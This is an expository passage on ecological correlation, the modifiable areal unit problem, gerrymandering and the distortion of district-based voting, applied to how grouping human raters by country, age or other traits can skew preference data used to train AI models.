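Robinson explained that an ecological correlation uses only each area's totals, such as how many residents are Black and how many are illiterate. Many different combinations of individuals produce the same totals, so the totals can't reveal how many Black residents are illiterate. Robinson also gave an exact formula for the relation between the two kinds of correlation. Let r be the correlation across all individuals and r_w the average correlation within areas. Let b_x and b_y be the shares of the variation in x and y that lie between areas.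 Then

ecological correlation = (r − r_w × √((1 − b_x)(1 − b_y))) / √(b_x × b_y)

In the example with 16 people, b_x is 20/31 and b_y is 14.5/56, and the formula correctly gives 0.998. When r is positive, the ecological correlation is larger than r unless the correlation within areas, r_w, is also larger than r, which Robinson considered very unusual. Merging areas lowers b_x and b_y, which raises the ecological correlation, but it also usually raises r_w, which lowers the ecological correlation. Robinson judged the first effect to be considerably stronger. The census figures fit that account, but Reynolds's simulations show that it doesn't always hold.

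The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds between group averages. Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, in a passage Gelman quotes in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), trace the name to a 1958 paper by Selvin and the idea back at least to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939. The fallacy can occur with a single fixed map, whereas the modifiable areal unit problem arises because the map could have been drawn differently.

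Group totals set some limits on what can be true of a group's members. *Problems of Scale and Zoning* (Mennis, 2019) gives the example of a candidate who wins 10% of the vote in a district with 100 white and 300 Hispanic voters. The candidate received 40 votes, so at most 40 of the white voters can have supported the candidate.

Suppose 55 of 100 raters in a country prefer answer A, and 50 of the 100 are women. Anywhere from 5 to 50 of the women could prefer A. If 95 raters prefer A, at least 45 of the women must. A country's total therefore narrows the possible range of women's preferences a lot when raters are nearly unanimous and very little when they are divided.

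### The opposite mistake

Robinson's paper persuaded many researchers to trust only data about individuals. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) argue that this can be just as misleading. They reanalysed the same census figures with a multilevel model, which simultaneously estimates the influence of people's own characteristics and of the states they live in.

The racial and immigrant make-up of the states couldn't explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the association between individuals' race or birthplace and their illiteracy weakened considerably. Illiteracy was strongly associated with Jim Crow laws, which segregated schools by race. According to Harvard Medical School's account of the research, states with these laws had higher illiteracy among both Black and white residents, and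 the effect was larger for Black residents.

Robinson's own tables suggest that the gap in illiteracy between Black and white residents depended heavily on location. In the Middle Atlantic states, 3.7% of Black residents and 3.5% of white residents were illiterate. States with Jim Crow laws also differed from the others in wealth and in many other ways, so the reanalysis can't show how much of the gap the laws themselves caused. But it does give good reason to doubt that a national correlation between race and illiteracy describes individuals apart from their circumstances.

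The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, who wrote a commentary on the reanalysis, gives an example from the 1968 presidential election. The segregationist George Wallace won a higher share of the vote in places with more Black residents, although surveys showed that Black voters were less likely to support him. White voters in those places must have been more likely to choose Wallace than white voters elsewhere. Area figures alone would have misled an analyst about Black voters, and a survey that didn't record where people lived would have missed the effect on white voters.

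A similar error is possible with raters. If women in one country dislike a certain kind of answer because of something particular to that country, recruiting women elsewhere won't produce the same judgements. Explaining why raters disagree may therefore require information about their surroundings.

### How often the choice of areas matters in research

Political scientists still often have more than one plausible set of areas to choose from. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, reviewed articles published from 2016 to 2020 in two leading journals. They found 238 that used data for areas, and they could identify a plausible alternative set of areas for 112 of these (47%). That is the share of studies exposed to the problem, and it doesn't mean that 47% of the findings would change.

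The team filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random values for three variables, which should have had little or no relation to one another. They then merged the cells into squares of various sizes, up to 10 by 10, and shifted the boundaries one cell east or south. The estimated relations stayed close to zero when all values were equally likely. But when some values were more likely than others, one variable had a significant negative relation to the outcome across single cells and a significant positive one in most of the merged versions.

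The team also checked how often two ways of dividing the grid led to the same conclusion. In one setting, nearly a third of the pairs disagreed, and even in the most consistent setting more than 10% did. For the variable they report in the main text, all the disagreements were about whether an effect was statistically significant. A small change can push a result across the significance threshold if it is already close, so these rates partly reflect the use of a yes-or-no cutoff.

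Similar problems appeared in real data. One published study had used exposure to imports and immigration to explain support for Brexit across fairly small British regions. When Lee and colleagues used the larger regions common in related research, some of the models no longer showed a significant link between imports and support for Brexit. In some models, regions with more immigrant arrivals were significantly less likely to support Brexit.

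The team also compared population density with the Democratic vote in 2020. Across congressional districts, the correlation ranged from almost perfectly negative in Idaho to almost perfectly positive in Minnesota and Louisiana. The Idaho figure means little because the state has only two districts, and a straight line always fits two points. Anyone who compares preferences across two or three large groups of raters has the same problem.

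Researchers often respond by repeating their analysis with one other set of areas. Lee and colleagues doubt that this proves much unless only a few sets are plausible. They recommend basing the choice of areas on the research question. For example, a study of how municipal politics affects violence in Mexico should use municipalities, because that is where the supposed cause operates. Smaller areas aren't automatically better, since an analyst who splits up a municipality may count one political decision as many separate pieces of evidence.

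Duque and colleagues offer a statistical test, S-maup, for how far the areas in a data set can be merged without strongly affecting the data. Its inputs are the number of original areas, the number of regions after merging, and how closely neighbouring areas resemble each other. The score runs from near 0 for data that merging hardly affects to near 1 for data that it affects strongly, and the analyst compares it with a critical value from simulations. In those simulations, merging removed less variance when neighbouring areas were alike and when many regions remained.

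The team applied the test to a standard wage equation, which predicts earnings from schooling and work experience, using data on 688,310 South African workers in 206 municipalities. The test indicated that the results would still hold if the municipalities were merged into as few as about 136 regions, but not into the country's 52 districts or nine provinces. To check this, the team merged the municipalities into 136 regions in 1,000 random ways. At least 98.7% of the estimates for each part of the equation stayed within the original 95% confidence intervals.

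S-maup is a useful early warning, but it tests only whether merging areas changes a variable's variance. It can't predict whether a correlation will rise or fall, or identify a boundary that would reverse a particular result. In simulations, it usually detected more than 97% of the variables that merging affected, but only 49% with 900 areas and very similar neighbours.

### From areas to raters

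Most of this research concerns correlations, so the Iowa results don't imply that redrawing groups would change an ordinary pooled target. They are more relevant when a developer first reduces each group to a winner or a separate score, as in the example with 300 raters, or when researchers draw conclusions about individuals from group averages.

Suppose a team collects ratings from 100 people in each of 20 countries and finds a correlation of 0.9 between a country's average religiosity and its raters' average preference for cautious answers. Under the simple model of shared influence and individual chance, the correlation across individual raters would be only about 0.08. A developer who relied on the country averages to give religious users more cautious answers would often misjudge what those users prefer. Researchers need individual ratings to test how well a rater's demographics predict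 that rater's choices.

Rater groups also differ from areas on a map in that their members don't have to be neighbours. Age is a partial exception, since its categories have a natural order. Six age bands can be merged into three brackets in ten ways if each bracket must be continuous, but in 90 ways if any bands can be combined. Countries, religions and occupations usually have no order to limit the choice. With 99 categories, as many as Iowa has counties, there are roughly 10^74 ways to form six groups.

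Few developers would consider most of these divisions, because they usually want groups with recognisable names. The freedom to choose among them matters more when an algorithm clusters raters by how they rate, or when someone tries many groupings and keeps one after seeing the results. S-maup also can't be applied to raters directly, because raters have no neighbours. Its main finding probably still holds in a general form, since merging groups that already agree loses little information.

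The biggest practical difference is that developers often have the individual ratings. Mennis notes that census and health agencies publish figures for areas to protect privacy, so outside researchers cannot recover the individual records. A developer with individual choices can measure relations between individuals directly and recalculate any result under other groupings. Wong describes a similar approach in geography, where analysts report the range of results from several maps.

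Even with data on individual raters, developers must choose how to group them if the training method uses groups. Lee and colleagues describe the inability to study individuals from area figures as a problem of missing data, and the choice between possible areas as a problem of theory. A developer who wants to protect the least satisfied group still has to decide which groups count, and the purpose of the system is a better guide than convenience. For instance, it would make sense to group raters by country for answers that depend on national law, and by language for answers that depend on wording.

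Some developers may not have access to individual ratings. A ratings supplier might deliver only the majority's choice for each comparison, and privacy rules might require it to merge small groups or keep demographic details in a separate file. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* cites a similar lack of linked records as one reason health researchers still rely on group data. In federated training, where data stay on people's devices or with their institutions, the developer may receive only model updates.

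The effect of grouping raters depends on what data the developer receives. If the supplier reports how many raters in each group chose each answer, the developer can train on the pooled counts, but can't tell how preferences vary with any characteristic the supplier left out. If the supplier reports only each group's most popular answer, the way it grouped the raters may determine which answer training favours.

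## What electoral districts show about letting each group choose first

A ratings supplier that reports only each group's most popular answer counts ratings the way many countries count votes. Each district chooses a winner, and only the winners count towards the final result. Researchers have studied how much this can worsen the outcome, both in theory and on real electoral maps.

### How a minority can win most districts

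Suppose 25 people vote for party A or party B in five districts of five voters each. Nine vote for A and 16 for B.

| District | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Votes for B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Winner | A | A | A | B | B | A wins 3 to 2 |

A wins with 36% of the vote because the map packs some of B's supporters and cracks the rest. Packing concentrates a party's supporters in a few districts, which the party wins by more votes than it needs, as in districts 4 and 5. Cracking spreads supporters across districts where they fall short of a majority, as in districts 1 to 3. B has six votes in districts it loses and four surplus votes in districts it wins, so ten of its 16 votes make no difference, whereas A needs all of its votes to win its districts.

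Drawing boundaries to produce such a result is called gerrymandering. (Machine-learning researchers use "fairness gerrymandering" for a different problem, in which a model treats each listed group fairly but not some combinations of them.)

With many large districts, A needs slightly more than a quarter of the votes, since it can win by taking just over half of the votes in just over half of the districts. Each further layer halves this minimum. If one panel of raters chose for each country and the countries then chose for their region, an answer could win most regions with the support of about an eighth of the raters.

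### How much value the winner can lose

*The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) calculates how bad the winner of such an election can be. In its model, each voter divides a total value of 1 among m alternatives. The voters belong to k districts, each district chooses one alternative, and the alternative that wins the most districts wins overall. Districts can also have different weights. Distortion here is the worst case over all possible values and all ways of dividing the voters into k districts.

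The model covers districts that know exactly how much their members value each alternative. Even then the best alternative can lose, as an example from the paper with seven voters shows:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | District's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 (3 voters) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | C | 3 |
| District 2 (2 voters) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | A | 2 |
| District 3 (2 voters) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | B | 2 |
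| **All voters** | **3.9** | **1.7** | **1.4** | **C wins** | |

C wins although it has the lowest total value, and A would have given the voters about 2.8 times as much. District 1 chose C by a margin of only 0.1, and the voters in district 2 valued only A, but the final count leaves out both facts because each district reports only its winner.

For districts of equal size and weight, the bounds are:

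| How each district chooses | Bound on distortion | With m = 3 and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total value | 1 + mk/2 | 8.5 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 1 + 3m²k/4 | 34.75 |

The first bound comes from an election in which every district has a different winner. The voters in A's district barely care about the result, so each values A at about 1/m. In a second district, everyone gives the full value of 1 to B. In each of the remaining k − 2 districts, B finishes a close second with almost half of the value. Counting in units of one district's total value, A gets 1/m and B gets

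1/m + 1 + (k − 2)/2 = 1/m + k/2

If a tie-break makes A the overall winner, B's total divided by A's is 1 + mk/2.

Plurality is worse because A can win its district with 1/m of the votes, from people who each value it at only 1/m, so its total value can be as low as 1/m². Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also prove that every deterministic rule based only on rankings has a worst case that grows at least in proportion to m²k.

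These worst cases can occur only when there are at least as many alternatives as districts. With three alternatives and five districts, the overall winner must carry at least two districts, so no election reaches 8.5 or 34.75. Repeating the argument with a winner that carries two districts gives worst cases of 4.75 and about 17.9.

Raters usually compare only two answers, which limits the loss further. If equally large groups vote by majority, the winning answer needs at least half the groups and at least half the raters in each of those groups. So at least a quarter of all raters prefer it, and each of them values it at 0.5 or more. It therefore has at least an eighth of the total value and the other answer has at most seven eighths, so the other answer can't be worth more than 7 times as much, however many groups there are. The same argument gives a limit of 3 for a single pool.

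Groups of unequal size can make the loss larger. With three answers and three groups of 100 raters that know their members' exact values, the bound on the loss is 5.5. If the groups have 50, 50 and 200 members but still get one vote each, the bound rises to 14.5, because a group of 50 can choose the winner while the group of 200 strongly prefers something else.

The bounds also depend on what the model assumes about preferences. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2021), in *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice*, treat voters and alternatives as points in a space and judge an outcome by how far voters are from the chosen alternative. The worst-case ratio then stays below a fixed limit for any number of districts. If the aim is a low average distance across districts, the limit is 3 when districts choose using exact distances, and somewhere between 7 and 11 when they use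 only rankings.

Randomness reduces the loss further. Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*, study a rule in which each group chooses a random member's favourite, and the winner is then drawn at random from the groups' choices. The rule's worst-case ratio is just below 3. If the groups are equally large, every person has the same chance of deciding the result, so redrawing the groups doesn't change any answer's chance of winning.

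### Random, bad and good partitions

To see what happens outside the worst case, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues used the Jester dataset, in which about 70,000 people rated jokes. They took the eight jokes with the most ratings and ran 1,000 simulations for each number of districts. Each simulation used 100 randomly chosen people. When they divided these people into districts at random, plurality's average distortion was 3.71% higher with five districts than with none, and 6.44% higher with 25.

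They then drew 100 random partitions for each group of people and kept the one with the highest distortion. With five districts, average distortion under plurality rose from 1.05 to 4.81. Using Borda count within each district barely helped, and distortion still rose from 1.01 to 4.61. Borda count is no longer immune to regrouping when each group passes on only its winner.

The almost fivefold increase is surprisingly large for a search of only 100 partitions, and it comes from a single dataset of joke ratings. The experiment still suggests that someone who chooses among many partitions can do far more damage than someone who divides people at random.

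Sometimes no partition of the raters into groups of a given size makes the best answer win. Suppose six raters form three pairs, each with a different favourite answer. Each rater gives a value of 0.7 to their pair's favourite and 0.3 to a shared answer, B. B gets 1.8 in total, and each favourite gets 1.4. But in any group of two raters, B gets 0.6 and at least one favourite gets 0.7 or more, so B loses every group however the developer divides the raters into three groups of two.

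Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable partition into equal districts exists is NP-complete. Finding one is therefore NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the numbers grow. The proof represents a list of numbers as an election, so that anyone who could always find the right districts could also divide the list into two equally long lists with the same sum, which is a known hard problem. When there are more voters than alternatives, as in most rating data, the proof covers five or more districts, and the question remains open for two, three and four.

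This hardness doesn't prevent bad partitions, which the simulations found by random search. It also doesn't apply to the more modest goal of selecting the answer with the most supporters in the whole pool. If districts choose by plurality, a developer can always achieve this by spreading each answer's supporters evenly across districts, so that every district resembles the pool. Assigning raters at random does roughly the same.

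### Testing a map against thousands of others

To judge whether a real map is unusual, researchers compare it with an ensemble, a large collection of computer-drawn maps that follow the same rules. Listing every possible map is out of the question. Even pairing up Minnesota's existing House districts to form Senate districts can be done in more than 6 × 10^18 ways, according to DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019), in *Recombination*. Their method draws a varied sample by starting from a valid map and repeating three steps:

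1. Merge two neighbouring districts.
2. Draw a random spanning tree, a set of links between adjacent precincts that connects them all without forming a loop. (Precincts are small voting areas.)
3. Cut one link so that the two parts have nearly equal populations, and make each part a new district. If no link works, draw another tree.

An older method moves one precinct at a time across a boundary, so it changes the map slowly. In a study of Virginia's House of Delegates, the results still depended on the starting map after ten million of these moves. About 20,000 recombination steps were enough to give similar results from different starting maps.

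Recombination favours compact districts, because they contain many more spanning trees than long, winding ones. DeFord and colleagues consider this an advantage. Most possible maps have winding districts, and officials would never adopt them, so a sample that gave every map an equal chance would be a poor basis for comparison.

Herschlag, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina*, drew about 24,000 maps of the state's 13 congressional districts, using an earlier sampling method. In 2012, Democratic candidates won more than half of the votes but only four seats. The team recounted the votes from 2012 and 2016 under every map, assuming that people would have voted for the same party in any district.

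| Map | Alternatives with the same seat split, 2012 votes | 2016 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Used in 2012 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Used in 2016 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Drawn by a panel of retired judges | 39% | 28% |

The votes and the number of districts stay the same throughout, so the differences in seats are zoning effects. The team also ranked each map's districts from most Republican to most Democratic. In both official maps, the three most Democratic districts had unusually many Democratic voters and the middle districts had unusually few, the pattern that packing and cracking produce. Small changes to the boundaries made both official maps less extreme but left the judges' map much the same, which is good evidence that the official maps were carefully designed.

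An unusual result doesn't by itself show that a map is unfair, and the comparison depends on which alternative maps the researchers allow. Herschlag, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct way to sample maps, although their results hardly changed when they tried other methods. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal courts couldn't decide how extreme a map must be to be unlawful. State courts have continued to hear such cases.

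### Bias that nobody intended

A map can favour one party even when the people who draw it ignore politics. In *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, Chen and Rodden (2013) studied Florida, where the 2000 presidential election was almost exactly tied. Their program built districts by merging neighbouring precincts and then adjusting the boundaries until the populations were nearly equal. It used no information about party or race.

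When the maps had 25 compact districts, the Republican, George W. Bush, won 61% of them on average, and between 14 and 17 districts in each map. The researchers also drew 250 maps without trying to make the districts compact. Bush won a majority of the districts in every one of these, between 14 and 19 of the 25.

This is because of where Democrats lived. The Democratic candidate, Al Gore, won more than 80% of the vote in almost 800 precincts, mostly in city centres, while Bush did so in only 80. Compact districts in large cities therefore packed Democrats together. Smaller Democratic towns usually ended up in larger, moderately Republican districts, where their votes had little effect.

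With two districts, each party always won one because the overall vote was tied. As the number of districts rose, the Republican advantage grew quickly, then slowly shrank once districts were small enough for some Democratic towns to win their own. In New Jersey, where Democrats were more evenly spread, the simulations slightly favoured Democrats.

Florida's official map gave Bush a majority in 68% of its districts, at the edge of the simulated range, so Chen and Rodden couldn't show that the map's designers had intended to help Republicans.

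*Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2022) compared the congressional maps drawn after the 2020 census with 5,000 simulated alternatives. It estimated that biased maps gave Republicans 8.6 extra seats in some states and Democrats 6.2 in others. Democrats needed 51.1% of the national vote to win half the seats under the official maps, and 50.9% under the simulated ones. Most of the Republicans' national advantage therefore came from where voters lived and from the rules for drawing districts.

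Biases that cancel out in the national total still affect individual districts. The official maps had 34 highly competitive districts, compared with 50 in the simulations.

District boundaries matter more for groups that are spread less evenly. In *Race, space, and the geography of representation*, Fowler describes tens of thousands of random maps of Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts. People over 65 made up about 15% of the state's population, and their share of a typical district differed from that by one or two percentage points. Black residents made up about 12% of the population, but their share differed from the state average by 12 to 14 points in an average map. Black residents formed a majority in up to three districts, while older people never did.

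Fowler also warns against treating random maps as neutral. Black residents of Philadelphia live close together partly because lenders and property developers excluded them from other areas, and random maps reflect that segregation.

### How far the comparison with raters goes

The comparison with electoral districts holds only when a developer reduces each group of raters to a winner or a majority label, since a pooled count has no districts to pack or crack. The bounds for district elections also don't cover rules that average score gaps or focus on the worst-off group, which keep more information about each group than its winner.

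Chen and Rodden's results are probably more relevant to AI training than deliberate gerrymandering is. Developers seldom have a reason to rig the groups, but an answer's supporters may still be concentrated in a few groups. Suppose a developer recruits 100 raters in each of ten countries. In three countries 95% of them prefer answer A to answer B, and in the other seven 45% do. Overall, 60% of the raters prefer A, but B wins in seven of the ten countries.

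A reward model trained on the individual choices would score A 0.41 above B, while one trained on the ten country labels would score A 0.85 below B. If β = 5 and the two answers start out equally likely, the idealised formula implies that the trained language model would give A 88% of the time with the first reward model and about 1% of the time with the second.

If the developer grouped the same people by month of birth, A would probably win in nearly every group, and training on those labels would exaggerate the majority's preference instead of reversing it.

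Rater groups also lack the rules about population and connected territory that researchers use to decide which electoral maps to compare. Anyone auditing rater groups with an ensemble would first have to decide which groupings are plausible.

An election also produces one result, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. If majority labels are wrong in different directions on different prompts, some of the errors might cancel out, much as the biases of different states do. The errors would add up if the same kind of answer kept losing because its supporters were always in the same few groups.

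A developer can't use the worst-case bounds to estimate how likely any of this is, because the bounds assume the most harmful combination of preferences. The risk in practice depends on how strongly raters' preferences correlate with the groups the developer puts them in.

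## How far rater groups differ, and how much of the disagreement follows group lines

Researchers can measure how strongly raters' preferences correlate with their groups by comparing the groups' averages, or by working out how much of the disagreement among individuals lies between groups rather than within them. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same ratings.

Suppose two groups of equal size compare answers A and B, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer A. If a preference for A counts as 1 and a preference for B as 0, the overall average is 0.5, and the variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total variance.

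| Share preferring A in each group | Share of variance between groups | Correct guesses from the group label |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 55% |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 60% |
| 80% and 20% | 36% | 80% |

In the 60–40 case, someone who knows a rater's group can guess that rater's choice only slightly better than a coin toss. But the two groups have opposite majorities, so a developer who keeps only each group's majority choice would treat them as complete opposites. The partition effect can therefore be large even when only a small share of the variance is between groups.

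### Rankings by region in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They collected the data in November and December 2023, so the models are long out of date, but few other datasets record so much about the raters. The researchers recruited English speakers through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies. They matched the UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas elsewhere to recruit similar numbers of people from each region of the world. The whole sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

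Participants held 8,011 conversations. In each one, the participant wrote an opening message, read answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. The team asked each person for two conversations on any topic, two on a topic connected to their values, and two on a controversial topic.

The researchers then ranked the models by how often each beat the others, giving more credit for wins against highly ranked models. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa.

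Some of these moves could be due to chance. When the team repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate. The UK and US samples each had at least 300 people, which left at most 900 for all the other regions combined. The three moves are also striking examples from a comparison of 21 models across several regions, so the typical move was probably smaller.

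A bigger problem is that participants chose their own prompts. If people in Africa asked more of the questions that Mistral 7B answered well, the model would rank higher there even if preferences were the same everywhere. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might be weak.

Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and people in the US asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. Model rankings changed with the topic. Zephyr 7B did very well in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

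The team reduced this problem by ranking the models on 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each type of conversation. Some of the problem remains, because two conversations about controversies can be about different ones. The team also looked at groups of nearly identical prompts. One group, which asked whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People still rated answers to such prompts differently, which is good evidence that their tastes differ but weaker evidence that tastes differ by region.

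PRISM also has only one rater per conversation, so researchers can't use it to test directly for a partition effect. Such a test would require sorting the people who rated the same answer into different groups.

### When some raters choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also used the data to simulate a small group choosing a model for a whole population. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, let each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everyone. Some groups of 100 contained only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. They repeated the exercise for the UK.

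Smaller groups chose poor models more often. In the US, groups of 100 men also tended to choose models that satisfied the population less than those chosen by groups of 100 drawn from the full sample. For any target level of average satisfaction, the all-male groups were no more likely to reach it, and usually less likely.

Groups of 100 white participants appeared to do better for the US population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size, but worse for participants who weren't white. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed this loss.

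No model came close to satisfying everyone. A US participant shown answers from the most popular model and three others picked at random would have a 45% chance of preferring the popular model's answer, compared with 25% by luck. That chance could only be lower against all 20 other models at once.

All these results are composition effects, because different people choose the model each time.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

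*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found that age divides raters more than ethnicity or politics does. The three researchers work for Prolific and used it to recruit 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

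The team fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. Each language model has an overall score plus separate adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. This separates, for example, the effect of being young from the effect of being a Democrat, even though many people are both. Because the adjustments are added together, the method can't capture a preference that only young Democrats share.

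| Groups defined by | Average difference between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries.

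Ranks can exaggerate differences in taste. Many of the lower-ranked models had scores so close that the team couldn't reliably tell them apart, so a slight change in preferences can move one of them several places. The fall from second to tenth is more informative because the gaps between models were wider near the top. As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so part of the age effect may come from what people of different ages talk about.

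### Five countries, and answers that are too alike

A survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* avoided the problem of differing prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and had them professionally translated. Each participant saw 20 randomly selected prompts and chose one of four answers to each.

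One of the four answers was the default reply of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to express different values, one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them. About 70% of the prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. A participant's score on a scale is the average of their chosen answers, with 0 for one end, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 1 for the other end.

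Scores varied widely within all five countries. The most common scores were near the middle, but every country had a substantial number of people in each of the four combinations of values, such as traditional and self-expressive. Knowing a rater's country therefore leaves much uncertainty about which answers they would prefer.

Part of this spread is probably due to chance. About 14 of the 20 prompts covered the two scales, roughly seven for each. If everyone picked at random among the three selected answers, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey therefore overstates how much stable preferences vary within a country. Chance affects national averages much less.

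The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were both secular and self-expressive, and their scores matched those of only 41% of people. This narrow range makes it harder to learn what people prefer, because developers usually ask raters to choose between answers that such models wrote. For example, a grieving person might want a reply that draws on religious faith, but can't express that preference if all the answers are secular.

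When the researchers sampled sets of four independent answers from each model, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, contained a traditional answer. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another would choose a religious answer over a secular one, a gap of 60 percentage points. If 15% of the comparisons offer that choice and the groups agree on the rest, the average gap in the data is 9 points, and a researcher could easily conclude that the groups hardly differ.

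As a simple remedy, the researchers asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether this affects training. An AI judge simulated a rater who always prefers one set of values, such as traditional ones, and the team trained models on the judge's choices. With independently sampled answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original models only about half the time, so they had barely learned the preference. The same happened with the original PRISM answers, although they came from 21 different models. With the more varied answers, the win rate rose to between 70% and 90%. The same judge chose the preferred answers in every case, so the difference came from the answers it had to choose from.

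The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same answers. Anyone using the dataset can therefore regroup those annotators and see whether the winning answer changes, which they can't do with PRISM.

### What group labels add to individual ratings

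If disagreement followed group lines closely, knowing a rater's age or gender would help predict their judgements. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. They started with a neural network that had a separate final layer for each rater, which learned that person's rating habits. They then added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups at random, which kept the extra layers but made the group labels meaningless.

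Some of the results in the table are F1 scores, which measure how well a model identifies both toxic and non-toxic comments. A perfect score is 100.

| Annotators | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

The real groups gave no statistically significant improvement over either alternative for any of the four characteristics. Without the shuffled control, the small gain for the youngest annotators might have looked like an effect of age.

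This experiment is a hard test of group labels, because the network was trained on an average of about 17 judgements per annotator, and a label can help only if it adds information to those judgements. Developers, by contrast, often know a user's country or age but have no ratings from that person.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested that case. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They then trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each annotator's rating. The model received the text alone, or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with the annotator's ID number, or with both.

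For annotators in the training data, demographic details improved the model's predictions somewhat, and identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the numbers alone. For new annotators, adding demographic details gave almost no improvement over predictions from the text alone.

The team found a likely explanation by comparing annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data with annotators whose combination was very common. Demographic details helped mostly with the first group. The model had apparently used unusual combinations to identify individual annotators, and had learned little about how groups such as older women rate texts.

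This is strong evidence that these four characteristics predict individual judgements poorly, at least for American annotators and general texts, but it isn't evidence that group averages are equal. In the 60–40 example, group labels account for 4% of the variance, which a language model could easily miss in noisy data. The rankings by age and region average over hundreds or thousands of people, which makes small group differences visible.

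Other research has found more benefit from demographic details. The follow-up cites a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which these details improved predictions of individual ratings, but raters' identification numbers did not. Demographic details probably help more when the text concerns the rater's own group. For instance, LGBTQ raters tend to rate homophobic comments as more toxic than other raters do.

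An estimated difference between rater groups can also be large without being statistically significant. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), participants chose between a risky answer and a version that reduced the risk, and preferred the safer version 66.8% of the time. Location, language and experience had no significant overall effect, but the estimated odds of preferring the safer version were 50% lower for people with a South Asian first language than for native English speakers. If the English speakers were close to the average of 67%, the South Asian language group would have preferred the safer version about 50% of the time. A gap of that size would matter for training if it were real, so the result is better read as uncertain than as proof that the groups agree.

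### Disagreement within a single pool

Even raters from a very narrow pool can disagree widely. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students at one university each read 60 pairs of short stories by language models and chose the better story in each pair. Their agreement was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

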